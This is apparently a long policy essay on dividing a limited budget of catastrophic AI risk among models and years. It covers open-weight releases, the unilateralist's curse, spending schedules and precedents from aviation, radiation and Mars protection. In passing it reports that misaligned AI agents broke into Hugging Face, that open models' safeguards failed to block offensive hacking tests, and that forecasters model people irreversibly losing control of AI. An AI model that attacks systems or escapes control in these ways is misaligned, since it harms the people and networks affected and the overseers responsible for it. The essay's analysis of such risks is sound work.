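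The release factor covers one year, so it leaves out everything in the previous table. A model with a yearly risk of 2 in a million under public hosted access would use 4 in a million of the risk budget over two years of hosting. If it were published and carried twice that yearly risk for ten years, it would use 40 in a million. The total is ten times higher because easier access doubles the yearly risk and the period is five times as long. Whether the release factor should be 2 or 3 therefore matters less than whether the yearly risk will grow or shrink.

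### Whether the benefits should offset the charge

Open-weight models have advantages. AISI mentions that users can run them without sending data to a developer and adapt them to special tasks. The developer can't change or discontinue a model that people already rely on, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026) reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. It also quotes Philip Rathle, a technology executive, who said that Hugging Face relied on open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to closed models that were capable enough.

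Only some of these advantages belong in a risk budget. If open weights help defenders or safety researchers prevent catastrophes, they lower the probability that the budget limits, and a regulator should subtract that reduction from the release's estimated risk. The evidence for the reduction should be as good as the evidence for the harm. The regulator should credit only what publication adds beyond the access a closed developer could give defenders. In the Hugging Face case, such access apparently wasn't available when the company needed it, which supports some credit for publication.

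Lower costs, privacy and competition don't make a catastrophe less likely, so they shouldn't reduce the charge for a published model. If a regulator let them reduce it from 20 to 5 in a million, the real risk from 50 such models would equal the entire 0.1% budget, but the accounts would show three-quarters of it left. The regulator could then approve another 150, bringing the real total to about 0.4%. These benefits can instead justify giving a published model a larger share of the budget, or persuade a society to accept a higher ceiling. Both choices can be debated publicly without understating the risk.

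### More developers and smaller shares

Published weights also increase the number of people who can build on a capable model, and training a similar one from scratch becomes easier with time. The example's five developers account for 50 developer-years over the decade, each with a share of 20 in a million. If the number of capable developers doubles every year, the decade contains

5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 developer-years,

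and an equal share shrinks about a hundredfold.

| How the number of developers grows from five | Developer-years in the decade | Equal share of the budget per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 50 | 20 in a million |
| One more each year | 95 | 10.5 in a million |
| Doubles every two years | 310 | 3.2 in a million |
| Doubles every year | 5,115 | 0.2 in a million |

If the number of developers doubled every year, the regulator left each one's share at 20 in a million, and every developer used its full share, the budget would run out during the fourth year. By the end of the decade, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10%. Cutting the share in time to prevent this would take allowance away from companies that had planned around it, which raises a question of fairness between early and late entrants.

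Yearly doubling would produce 2,560 developers in the tenth year. That isn't plausible for companies at the frontier, where each new model needs a lot of money and computing power. It is more plausible for developers whose models exceed some fixed level of danger, because that level doesn't rise as the frontier advances. An undated overview by the AI Safety Fundamentals team gives an early example. Within about eighteen months of OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-3, roughly six developers had released models of similar size, though some researchers thought the Chinese ones performed significantly worse. A regulator should therefore count every developer whose models exceed the fixed level, including those behind the frontier.

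When someone modifies a published model, the regulator could count the same risk twice, because the original developer's lifetime charge already covers harm from modified copies. If the regulator also charges the person who modified the model, it should charge only for the risk that the modification adds.

### How far behind the open models are

No source measures how quickly the number of capable developers is growing. Researchers have measured a narrower quantity, the time the best open model takes to match what the best closed model could do earlier. According to *Open-weight models* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, this lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, is 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla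 campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's. The most recent measurement is from December, when Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

The lag is probably longer for hacking. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February. On the 32-step network attack from the earlier tests of computing power, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI gives less weight to the longer attack because it has fewer tests of that kind, and warns that its results don't carry over to other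 abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

Some gaps in hacking ability look wider. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of this work. In July, Dennison told SC Media that no open model came close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack, although GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude at finding one common type of flaw. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

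By November, the gap between downloadable and restricted models was small on at least one test. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated networks. Mediafax reports that a DeepSeek model anyone can download met 73% of the objectives, while an OpenAI model available only to approved users met 81%. In the harder of two scenarios, where the attacker had to cross from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

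Together, these results suggest that limits on access to a new closed model give society between three months and a year, which defenders can use to fix the flaws the model finds. But people setting a ten-year budget can't treat a capability as contained just because its first developer hosts it carefully, since a published model may offer much the same ability within a year.

### Falling costs

The price of using a capable model matters because a cheap attack is easy to repeat. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at its 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The V4-Pro attempt also got less far, so these costs are not directly comparable. On tasks that V4-Pro and the older Claude model both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the Claude model $12.50, about 45 times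 as much. Vals found a smaller difference in November, when an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

Training costs affect how many developers can build such a model. In Epoch AI's table of models, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4 on the combined index and needed an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi K2.5, published six months later, scores 148.2 and needed about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or roughly 86 times fewer. GPT-5 scores slightly higher and needed about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, though its estimate is similarly speculative. Computing power is only one of the costs of building a model, but using a tenth as much or less would put a given ability within reach of many more organisations.

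### The unilateralist's curse

As more developers become able to publish a dangerous model, it becomes more likely that one of them will, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) models it with N people who can each take an action that affects everyone. The action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

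If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly seeing a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for the risk from many releases. When the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single decision-maker goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. People's judgements are correct on average whatever the size of the group, but the most optimistic member determines whether the action happens.

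Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and the release required only one landowner to judge that a few rabbits would do little harm.

The calculation assumes that people make errors independently. AI developers who rely on the same tests and safety methods would tend to make the same errors, which weakens the curse. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. Commercial interest strengthens the curse, because a developer that profits from publication has a reason to look for a favourable estimate.

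One remedy requires no communication between developers. Each can ask what it should believe if it is the only one that wants to publish, and require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before it acts. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold for four people is an estimated value of 1 instead of 0. This higher threshold reduces the chance that somebody takes a harmful action from 50% to about 9%, while an action with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

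In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas doubt that people can make such calculations in practice. They suggest deferring to laws or other institutions that would remove the bias if everyone followed them. A shared risk budget could be one such institution. A developer that thought a model safe to publish could argue for a lower charge but would still have to accept the regulator's decision.

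*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their call for conformity. This is a good objection for most decisions, because people who act without permission are sometimes right, and others can usually repair the damage when they are wrong. It is much weaker for extinction-level risks, because a surviving society's history cannot include its own extinction.

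### A reserve for outsiders

An agreement on a risk budget binds only those who join it. Waiting for everyone to join wouldn't help, because a single mistaken refusal can block an agreement that needs every developer's consent, which is the unilateralist's curse applied to vetoes. The members will probably have to start without some capable developers, whose models will still add to the danger.

The members could therefore set aside part of the budget for outsiders' models. Suppose outsiders publish two models a year, each with a constant risk of 2 in a million a year and so a lifetime charge of 20 in a million. Over the decade, these models would use 400 in a million of the budget, leaving 600 for the members' own 200 models, or 3 in a million each instead of 5. If the members ignored the outsiders and used the full budget, the total would be 1,400 in a million even though every member kept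 to its allocation.

Open models are only months behind, so the reserve has to be available from the first year. It should be set on the assumption that outsiders will publish most of the dangerous models they can build. If ten outsiders could each publish a model that the members have agreed to withhold, the unilateralist's curse alone gives an 82% chance that at least one of them will.

The reserve is an estimate of risk that exists anyway, and it does not permit outsiders to create that risk. Careful developers may fairly object that it shrinks their share of the budget because of careless developers' conduct, and that a company could leave the agreement and leave the remaining members to accommodate its risk. But the reserve also gives members a reason to bring outsiders in, help them with safeguards or strengthen defences against their models, because any risk this removes frees part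 of the budget for the members' own work.

A reserve fails if the outsiders' risk is too large. If the danger from their 20 published models grew by half every year, those models alone would carry a risk of about 0.45%, more than four times the budget. The members couldn't stay under the ceiling even if they stopped all their own releases. Slowing the spread of capabilities and improving defences would then matter more than any allocation of the budget. The most useful time to improve defences is the months before open models catch up.

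## Spending a risk budget over time

The example's budget covers ten years, but a catastrophe in the eleventh would be just as bad. A society that wants to limit the chance of a catastrophe ever happening needs a lifetime budget, and any constant yearly risk above zero will eventually exceed it. If the risk is p every year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe shrinks towards zero, and a budget B lasts only about B ÷ p years. A budget of 0.1% lasts about ten years at a risk of 0.01% a year, and about a thousand years at 1 in a million a year.

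To stay within a lifetime budget, the yearly risks must have a finite sum. The simplest way is to multiply the risk by the same factor q, smaller than 1, every year. If the first year's risk is r, the sum over all future years is

r + rq + rq² + … = r ÷ (1 − q).

A schedule that starts at 0.05% and halves each year adds up to 0.1% over all future years (0.05% ÷ 0.5). A schedule that starts at 0.01% and falls by a tenth each year has the same total (0.01% ÷ 0.1).

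| Yearly risk | Used after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% every year | 100 in a million | 500 | 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Starts at 0.05%, halves each year | 500 in a million | 969 | 999 | Just under 1,000 |
| Starts at 0.01%, falls by a tenth each year | 100 in a million | 410 | 651 | Just under 1,000 |

All three schedules stay within 0.1% for the decade. In the eleventh year, the constant schedule exceeds the limit, while the halving schedule still has a risk of about 1 in a million left to cover that year and all later ones.

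Halving the allowed risk each year is demanding for developers. With 20 models a year, each model's allocation drops from 25 in a million in the first year to about 0.05 in a million in the tenth, so models in the tenth year must be roughly 500 times safer than those in the first, although they will probably be far more capable. If the yearly risk falls by a tenth instead, the allocation per model drops from 5 in a million to 1.9 in a million over the same period. Some schedules eventually exceed any budget even though the yearly risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk in year n is 0.01% ÷ n, the total grows without limit, though it would take about 12,000 years to use up a budget of 0.1%.

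The annual risk can also rise before it falls. A society could allow little risk at first, more during a dangerous period and less each year after that, as long as the total stays within the budget.

### Conditions and transitions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, a distinction that helps in choosing a schedule for spending the budget. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that a state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks transition risks.

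Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI development. Operating a model of a given ability carries a state risk per month, and advancing to a stronger one carries a step risk per unit of ability gained. Without pauses or safety research, the total is

(state risk per month × months spent at each level) + (step risk per unit × ability gained).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running today's models carries a risk of 2 in a million a month and that moving to the next generation carries a risk of 30 in a million. If the move takes a year, the total is 24 + 30, or 54 in a million. If it takes two years, the total is 48 + 30, or 78 in a million. Slowing down by itself adds risk. It can lower the total only if people use the extra time to make the models or the transition safer.

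A regulator should budget for a state risk by multiplying its rate by the time it is expected to last, and needs either a way to end the condition or a reason to expect the rate to fall. For a step risk, the regulator should set aside a lump sum in advance. A monthly limit works badly for a step risk, because spreading the paperwork for one dangerous step over six months doesn't make the step safer. Each new frontier model is a small step, so a series of them also needs a finite total budget.

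Superintelligence might not be a pure step risk either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* expects total risk to stop growing once superintelligence is created, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new AI can prevent others. Gan's main calculation also includes no risk after the transition. But if people had to keep superintelligent systems under control year after year, the lump sum would cover only the first part of the risk.

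### Reasons to spend early

Waiting postpones the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the United States to prepare for a possible slowdown, but they also stress that AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. A delay could mean that people who are old or ill die before a cure arrives.

Bostrom (2026) bases his case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on such people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or another 400 if it goes well. Counting only years of life, that person breaks even at a 90% risk of immediate death. These numbers are invented. Bostrom's models also allow for safety progress, quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits,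 and they often favour accepting even high probabilities of catastrophe.

The result depends on counting only the interests of existing people. If future generations count as well, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of everyone alive, and the acceptable risk falls steeply. Bostrom says in a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. A society whose budget exists to prevent extinction can't use his paper to set its schedule, though it should know how much its caution may harm people alive today.

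Moving faster can also lower risk. If danger depends on the level of technology, a society that passes through each dangerous level in half the time runs half the risk there. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) combines this point with the effect of wealth. As people get richer, they will sacrifice more for safety, because an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and the future they stand to lose is worth more. Risk may then rise and later fall, a pattern the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a theory in which inequality follows the same path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate of technology that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk.

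Three assumptions limit what this means for AI. First, moving faster reduces state risk, so a society gains less from it when more of the danger comes from the steps themselves. Second, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the result for an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, not one in which AI capabilities advance faster than safety research. Third, the second mechanism needs a government that turns wealth into safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version, objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society is. No schedule could satisfy a lifetime budget if catastrophe is eventually unavoidable, which Aschenbrenner's earlier paper acknowledged may be the case if growth adds enough danger and research has diminishing returns.

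### How much risk growth could justify

In work from 2024 and 2025 that Gan cites, the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk to accept for the growth AI could bring, and how much to spend on reducing that risk. The answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, θ. At θ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and total wellbeing has an upper limit.

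Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and AI would permanently raise consumption by a large amount but carries a one-off risk of extinction. The highest risk that a person who cares only about their own life should accept is as follows:

| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk if θ = 1 | Acceptable risk if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
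| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | 14.3% |

When θ is 2, even unlimited wealth can't justify a one-time risk above one in seven. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a danger that recurs every year and reaches a stricter conclusion. When θ is above 1, its social planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Every acceptable risk in the table is more than a hundred times the example's 0.1% budget. So a society that adopts a budget that small must be counting something this calculation omits, most obviously people not yet born.

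### Reasons to spend late

The main reason to wait is that safety knowledge can make the same step less risky, so it uses less of the budget. Gan models the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Safety research at its usual share of computing power reduces all later danger by 8.3% each month. After a year of waiting, about 36% of the danger remains, so a release that would carry a risk of 5 in a million today would carry only 1.8 in a million.

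In this model, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That drop is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce these two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He notes that nobody has measured that productivity. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

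The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Because the first model is not very dangerous, the 12-month pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, even if researchers learned nothing during it. But at the end of the full-speed path, operating the strongest model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause there would carry a chance of catastrophe of over 40%.

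Bostrom gives what sounds like the opposite advice. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). The two views are compatible if developers can keep the finished model securely contained while they study it, and if studying a strong model teaches them much more than studying a weak one. Without secure containment, this late stage is the most dangerous time to pause.

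Gan also tests a more ambitious schedule, in which a developer uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, then follows the original development path one year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the developer can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and can keep most of the rest on safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, but this is still eighty times the example's risk budget. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

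A society can also save part of its allocation until it knows more about the danger, but it can't undo a disaster. The halving schedule makes little use of this option, because it spends half the lifetime budget in the first year, when safety knowledge is poorest. The schedule that falls by a tenth each year leaves more than a third of the budget unspent after a decade.

### The calls to pace the frontier

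In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI progress, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The signatories therefore wanted a way to control how fast the risk budget is spent before deciding what the rate should be.

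In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian ones.

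Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument for spending the risk budget late. Like Gan's model, it depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured. If that research turned out to be slow, a slowdown would mostly postpone the step risk and add months of state risk.

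A limit on pace also doesn't limit the total. Halving the number of releases a year would only make the example's budget last twenty years instead of ten. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the rate of risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk per company per month. But three companies running at that limit for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%, and one company would use ten times the example's ten-year budget in a month. Such a cap also needs a limit on how long companies may run near it.

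Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the proposed slowdown is far too small and that development should stop. He calculates that if humanity is six generations of models away from losing control, Anthropic's planned 14-day wait after each one would add only 84 days. The six generations are a guess, but a short wait after each step adds little time when only a few steps remain. One part of Amodei's November proposal is closer to a risk budget. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The pace would then depend on safety, but developers could still repeat an acceptable step indefinitely.

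### The bygones problem

A lifetime budget keeps a running total of risks that society has already survived. It isn't obvious why it should. The argument against doing so has three steps:

1. A risk that society has run without disaster can no longer harm anyone.
2. A limit on risk exists to prevent harm, so only risks that can still cause harm should count against it.
3. After every safe year, therefore, the whole budget is available again.

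The first premise holds for a model that developers have retired without leaving anything dangerous behind, but not for published weights, stolen copies or weapons that someone is still developing. If a published model carries a constant risk of 2 in a million a year for ten years, a safe first year removes only 2 of the 20 in a million, and the remaining 18 must still count against the budget.

The second premise is harder to reject. Imagine two societies with identical technology and prospects. One has used its whole risk budget and, by luck, avoided catastrophe, while the other has never taken a risk. Both are considering releasing the same model, with the same benefits and danger. It seems arbitrary to forbid only the first to release it, since its past doesn't make the new model more dangerous.

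Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. If only future risks count, all of them count, including those that society will take next year by the same reasoning. Suppose a society adopts the halving schedule but resets its budget every January. Each year it spends half of the full 0.1%, so its risk stays at 0.05% a year instead of declining. The total passes 0.1% in the third year, reaches 0.5% after a decade and comes to about 5% after a century. Renewing the example's ten-year budget every decade has the same effect more slowly, with a total of 9.5% over a thousand years. A budget that resets each time society survives doesn't limit the total risk, so someone who cares only about the future has good reason to reject it today.

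A society that sets an allocation for year five already assumes it will survive until then, because nobody needs an allocation after extinction. Surviving to year five is therefore also no reason to change the plan, unless the society learns something about the danger from having survived. With risks as small as those in the example, it would learn almost nothing from a safe decade.

The two identical societies do show that a running total is a commitment rather than a fact about danger. A society can have good reasons to revise a commitment, such as better evidence or an unforeseen medical benefit. Such reasons would be just as good if the society had spent nothing so far. Having survived earlier risks is not a reason of this kind, because a society that had spent nothing could not cite it.

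### When the budget runs out

To stay within a risk budget, a regulator must call a halt while some of the budget remains, because models already in use still pose a risk during the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause as ending the step risk, while the state risk continues at the level of the existing models and falls as safety knowledge grows.

Companies are unlikely to halt for long on their own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of the hacking ability of its model Astra, then released the model although outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built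 safely. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would know when to stop.

Governments could enforce a halt, though Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. It describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments could sustain the pause, because the supply chain has few suppliers and anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. But the old chips would have to be replaced first, so countries would need to begin well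 before the budget ran out.

A milder option is to borrow from later years' budgets. If the industry's limit is 100 in a million a year, it could use 150 this year and 50 the next without changing the total. This works between neighbouring years because the same companies will still be there to reduce their risk. Borrowing from the distant future is much less credible, because the people living then can't refuse, and the companies that borrowed may be gone by the time the reductions are due. Under the halving schedule, there would be almost nothing left to borrow after ten years.

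The most likely outcome is that someone raises the limit. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the twelve leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. Some corrections are legitimate. If better defences make a published model harmless, the regulator can return the part of the model's charge that covers future years, but it shouldn't return the part for past years, since that would reward luck.

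A regulator can avoid a sudden end to the budget by letting the industry use at most a tenth of what remains each year. The limits would be 100 in a million in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third, the same as in the schedule that falls by a tenth each year. If the industry used 200 in the first year, the second year's limit would fall from 90 to 80, so the industry would start repaying part of the excess immediately. The budget would never run out, but pressure to revise it would grow as the limits shrank. By the twentieth year, 20 new models would have to share 13.5 in a million, or less than 0.7 each.

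## How other fields have divided a total risk among many sources

Aviation regulators reached the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by dividing a larger total into a hundred equal parts. The limit is therefore one share of a total risk rather than a risk tolerance. Regulators of radiation, pesticides, spacecraft and falling satellites have also had to divide a total risk among many sources.

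### Aircraft failures

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, sets out the steps in its guidance on aircraft systems. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational causes and faults in the aircraft. Roughly 10% of these came from the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electronics. New designs shouldn't do worse, so the target for all system failures together became one serious accident per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" as EASA admits, that about a hundred different failures in an aircraft could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

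10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this division to the British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. At first those rules capped only the total risk. While certifying the aircraft, British officials found that checking the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which was "onerous and somewhat impractical". With a fixed share for each failure, engineers can check the brakes without waiting for anyone else's figures. But the shares add up to the target only if the assumed number of potentially catastrophic failures is about right. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each at its limit, would carry three times the intended risk. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, which could triple the total again.

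Besides dividing the risk, regulators forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable the failure is. The FAA stresses that its numbers are aids to engineering judgement, not targets for the accident rate. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft built under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. An AI regulator couldn't check its allocations this way, because with a budget of 0.1% per decade it would have almost no catastrophes to count.

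The method failed on the Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing misclassified a hazard. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The FAA's current scale allows a major failure about once per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

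Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement, but not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. In service, the faulty reading also set off several other alarms. On the flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that its staff will notice and stop a misbehaving agent. It would then rate the failure as minor and leave it out of the catastrophe budget.

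### Radiation from several sources

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national regulators follow, recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert of radiation a year from all regulated sources together. A millisievert is a unit of dose weighted by its expected harm to health. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural radiation, which usually gives a larger dose. The commission estimates that 1 millisievert adds roughly 50 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

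Because several sources may expose the same person, the commission also recommends a lower "constraint" for each, typically no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year. Three sources at the constraint would deliver 0.9 millisieverts, just within the limit. Setting the constraint doesn't require counting every source in a country, because only a few can give the same person a significant dose. Catastrophic AI risk is different because every model in the example endangers everyone, so all 200 count against the same total.

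National regulators enforce the limits, and not all of them divide the total among sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows each licensed operation to expose a member of the public to the full 1 millisievert, so two neighbouring operations could in principle expose the same person to 2 millisieverts while both comply. A separate US rule partly addresses this by capping exposure from the entire nuclear fuel cycle at 0.25 millisieverts. A rule that let each of five AI developers use society's entire risk tolerance would have the same flaw as the NRC's.

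### The pesticide risk cup

Until 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly judged pesticides one at a time. The Food Quality Protection Act then required it to add up a person's exposure from food, drinking water and household use, and to consider together all pesticides that harm the body by the same mechanism. Officials called the permitted total a "risk cup". It equals the dose the EPA considers safe, normally reduced tenfold as extra protection for children.

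Every approved use fills part of the cup, and once it is full the EPA has to restrict an old use before it can approve a new one. The law doesn't give each manufacturer a share. To add up pesticides of different strengths, the agency converts each dose into the equivalent dose of one reference chemical, so a dose of a pesticide twice as potent as the reference counts double. In 2000, manufacturers of the insecticide chlorpyrifos agreed to end nearly all household uses, which reduced children's exposure while many farm uses continued.

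The pesticide case comes closest to a working shared budget because one agency, the EPA, licenses every product and can measure residues on food. The process was still slow, as the EPA identified in 1999 that the organophosphates, the group that includes chlorpyrifos, share a mechanism of toxicity, but didn't finish assessing their combined risk until 2006. In 2021 it withdrew permission for all chlorpyrifos residues on food, but a court overturned the decision two years later.

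The cup is also narrower than a catastrophe budget. Pesticides that damage health in different ways get separate cups, whereas a budget for AI catastrophe has to add up the risk from every cause.

### The probability of contaminating Mars

Microbes carried from Earth could multiply on Mars, where nobody could remove them, and make it impossible to learn whether the planet ever had life of its own. Hall, a NASA official, described the chance to study untouched planets as a "once-in-forever opportunity" in *Planetary Quarantine*, an account of the American programme. To protect that opportunity, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, limited the total probability of contaminating a planet to 0.1% and divided that total among rival states. The AI example uses the same total by coincidence.

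The reasoning came from a 1965 paper by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman. They wanted a 99.9% chance of completing many biological experiments before contamination spoiled Mars. They envisaged 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recalled in *Contamination of Mars* that these values were tentative and that the paper had invited readers to choose their own.

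A COSPAR study group met in Florence in May 1964, and each participant supplied a best estimate for the uncertain quantities. COSPAR then adopted two limits. The chance that a landing craft carried even one living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hit the planet by accident could be no more than 3 in 100,000. With Sagan and Coleman's numbers of missions, these limits add up to

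60 × 0.01% + 30 × 0.003% = 0.69%,

or about seven times the 0.1% total. They are consistent with it only if no more than one in seven of these events leads to contamination. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) reports an early estimate that a microbe released on Mars was almost certain to grow. On that estimate, the safety margin had to come from microbes that died on the way or stayed trapped inside the spacecraft.

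In an early proposal for Venus, L. D. Jaffe wanted no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a mission would contaminate the planet. He estimated the chance that a microbe would find suitable conditions there at 1 in 1,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gave a permitted 1 in 10 chance of releasing microbes.

### Shares for states and missions

A COSPAR subcommittee recommended the 0.1% total in 1966, and COSPAR adopted it in 1969. The total applied to each planet during its "period of biological exploration", which one version set as 1968 to 1988. According to NASA, COSPAR had previously set limits for individual missions itself, but it now gave each state a share of the total to divide.

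| Who received the allocation | Permitted probability of contaminating the planet |
|---|---|
| All states | 1,000 in a million (0.1%) |
| United States | 440 in a million |
| Soviet Union | 440 in a million |
| All other states together | 120 in a million |
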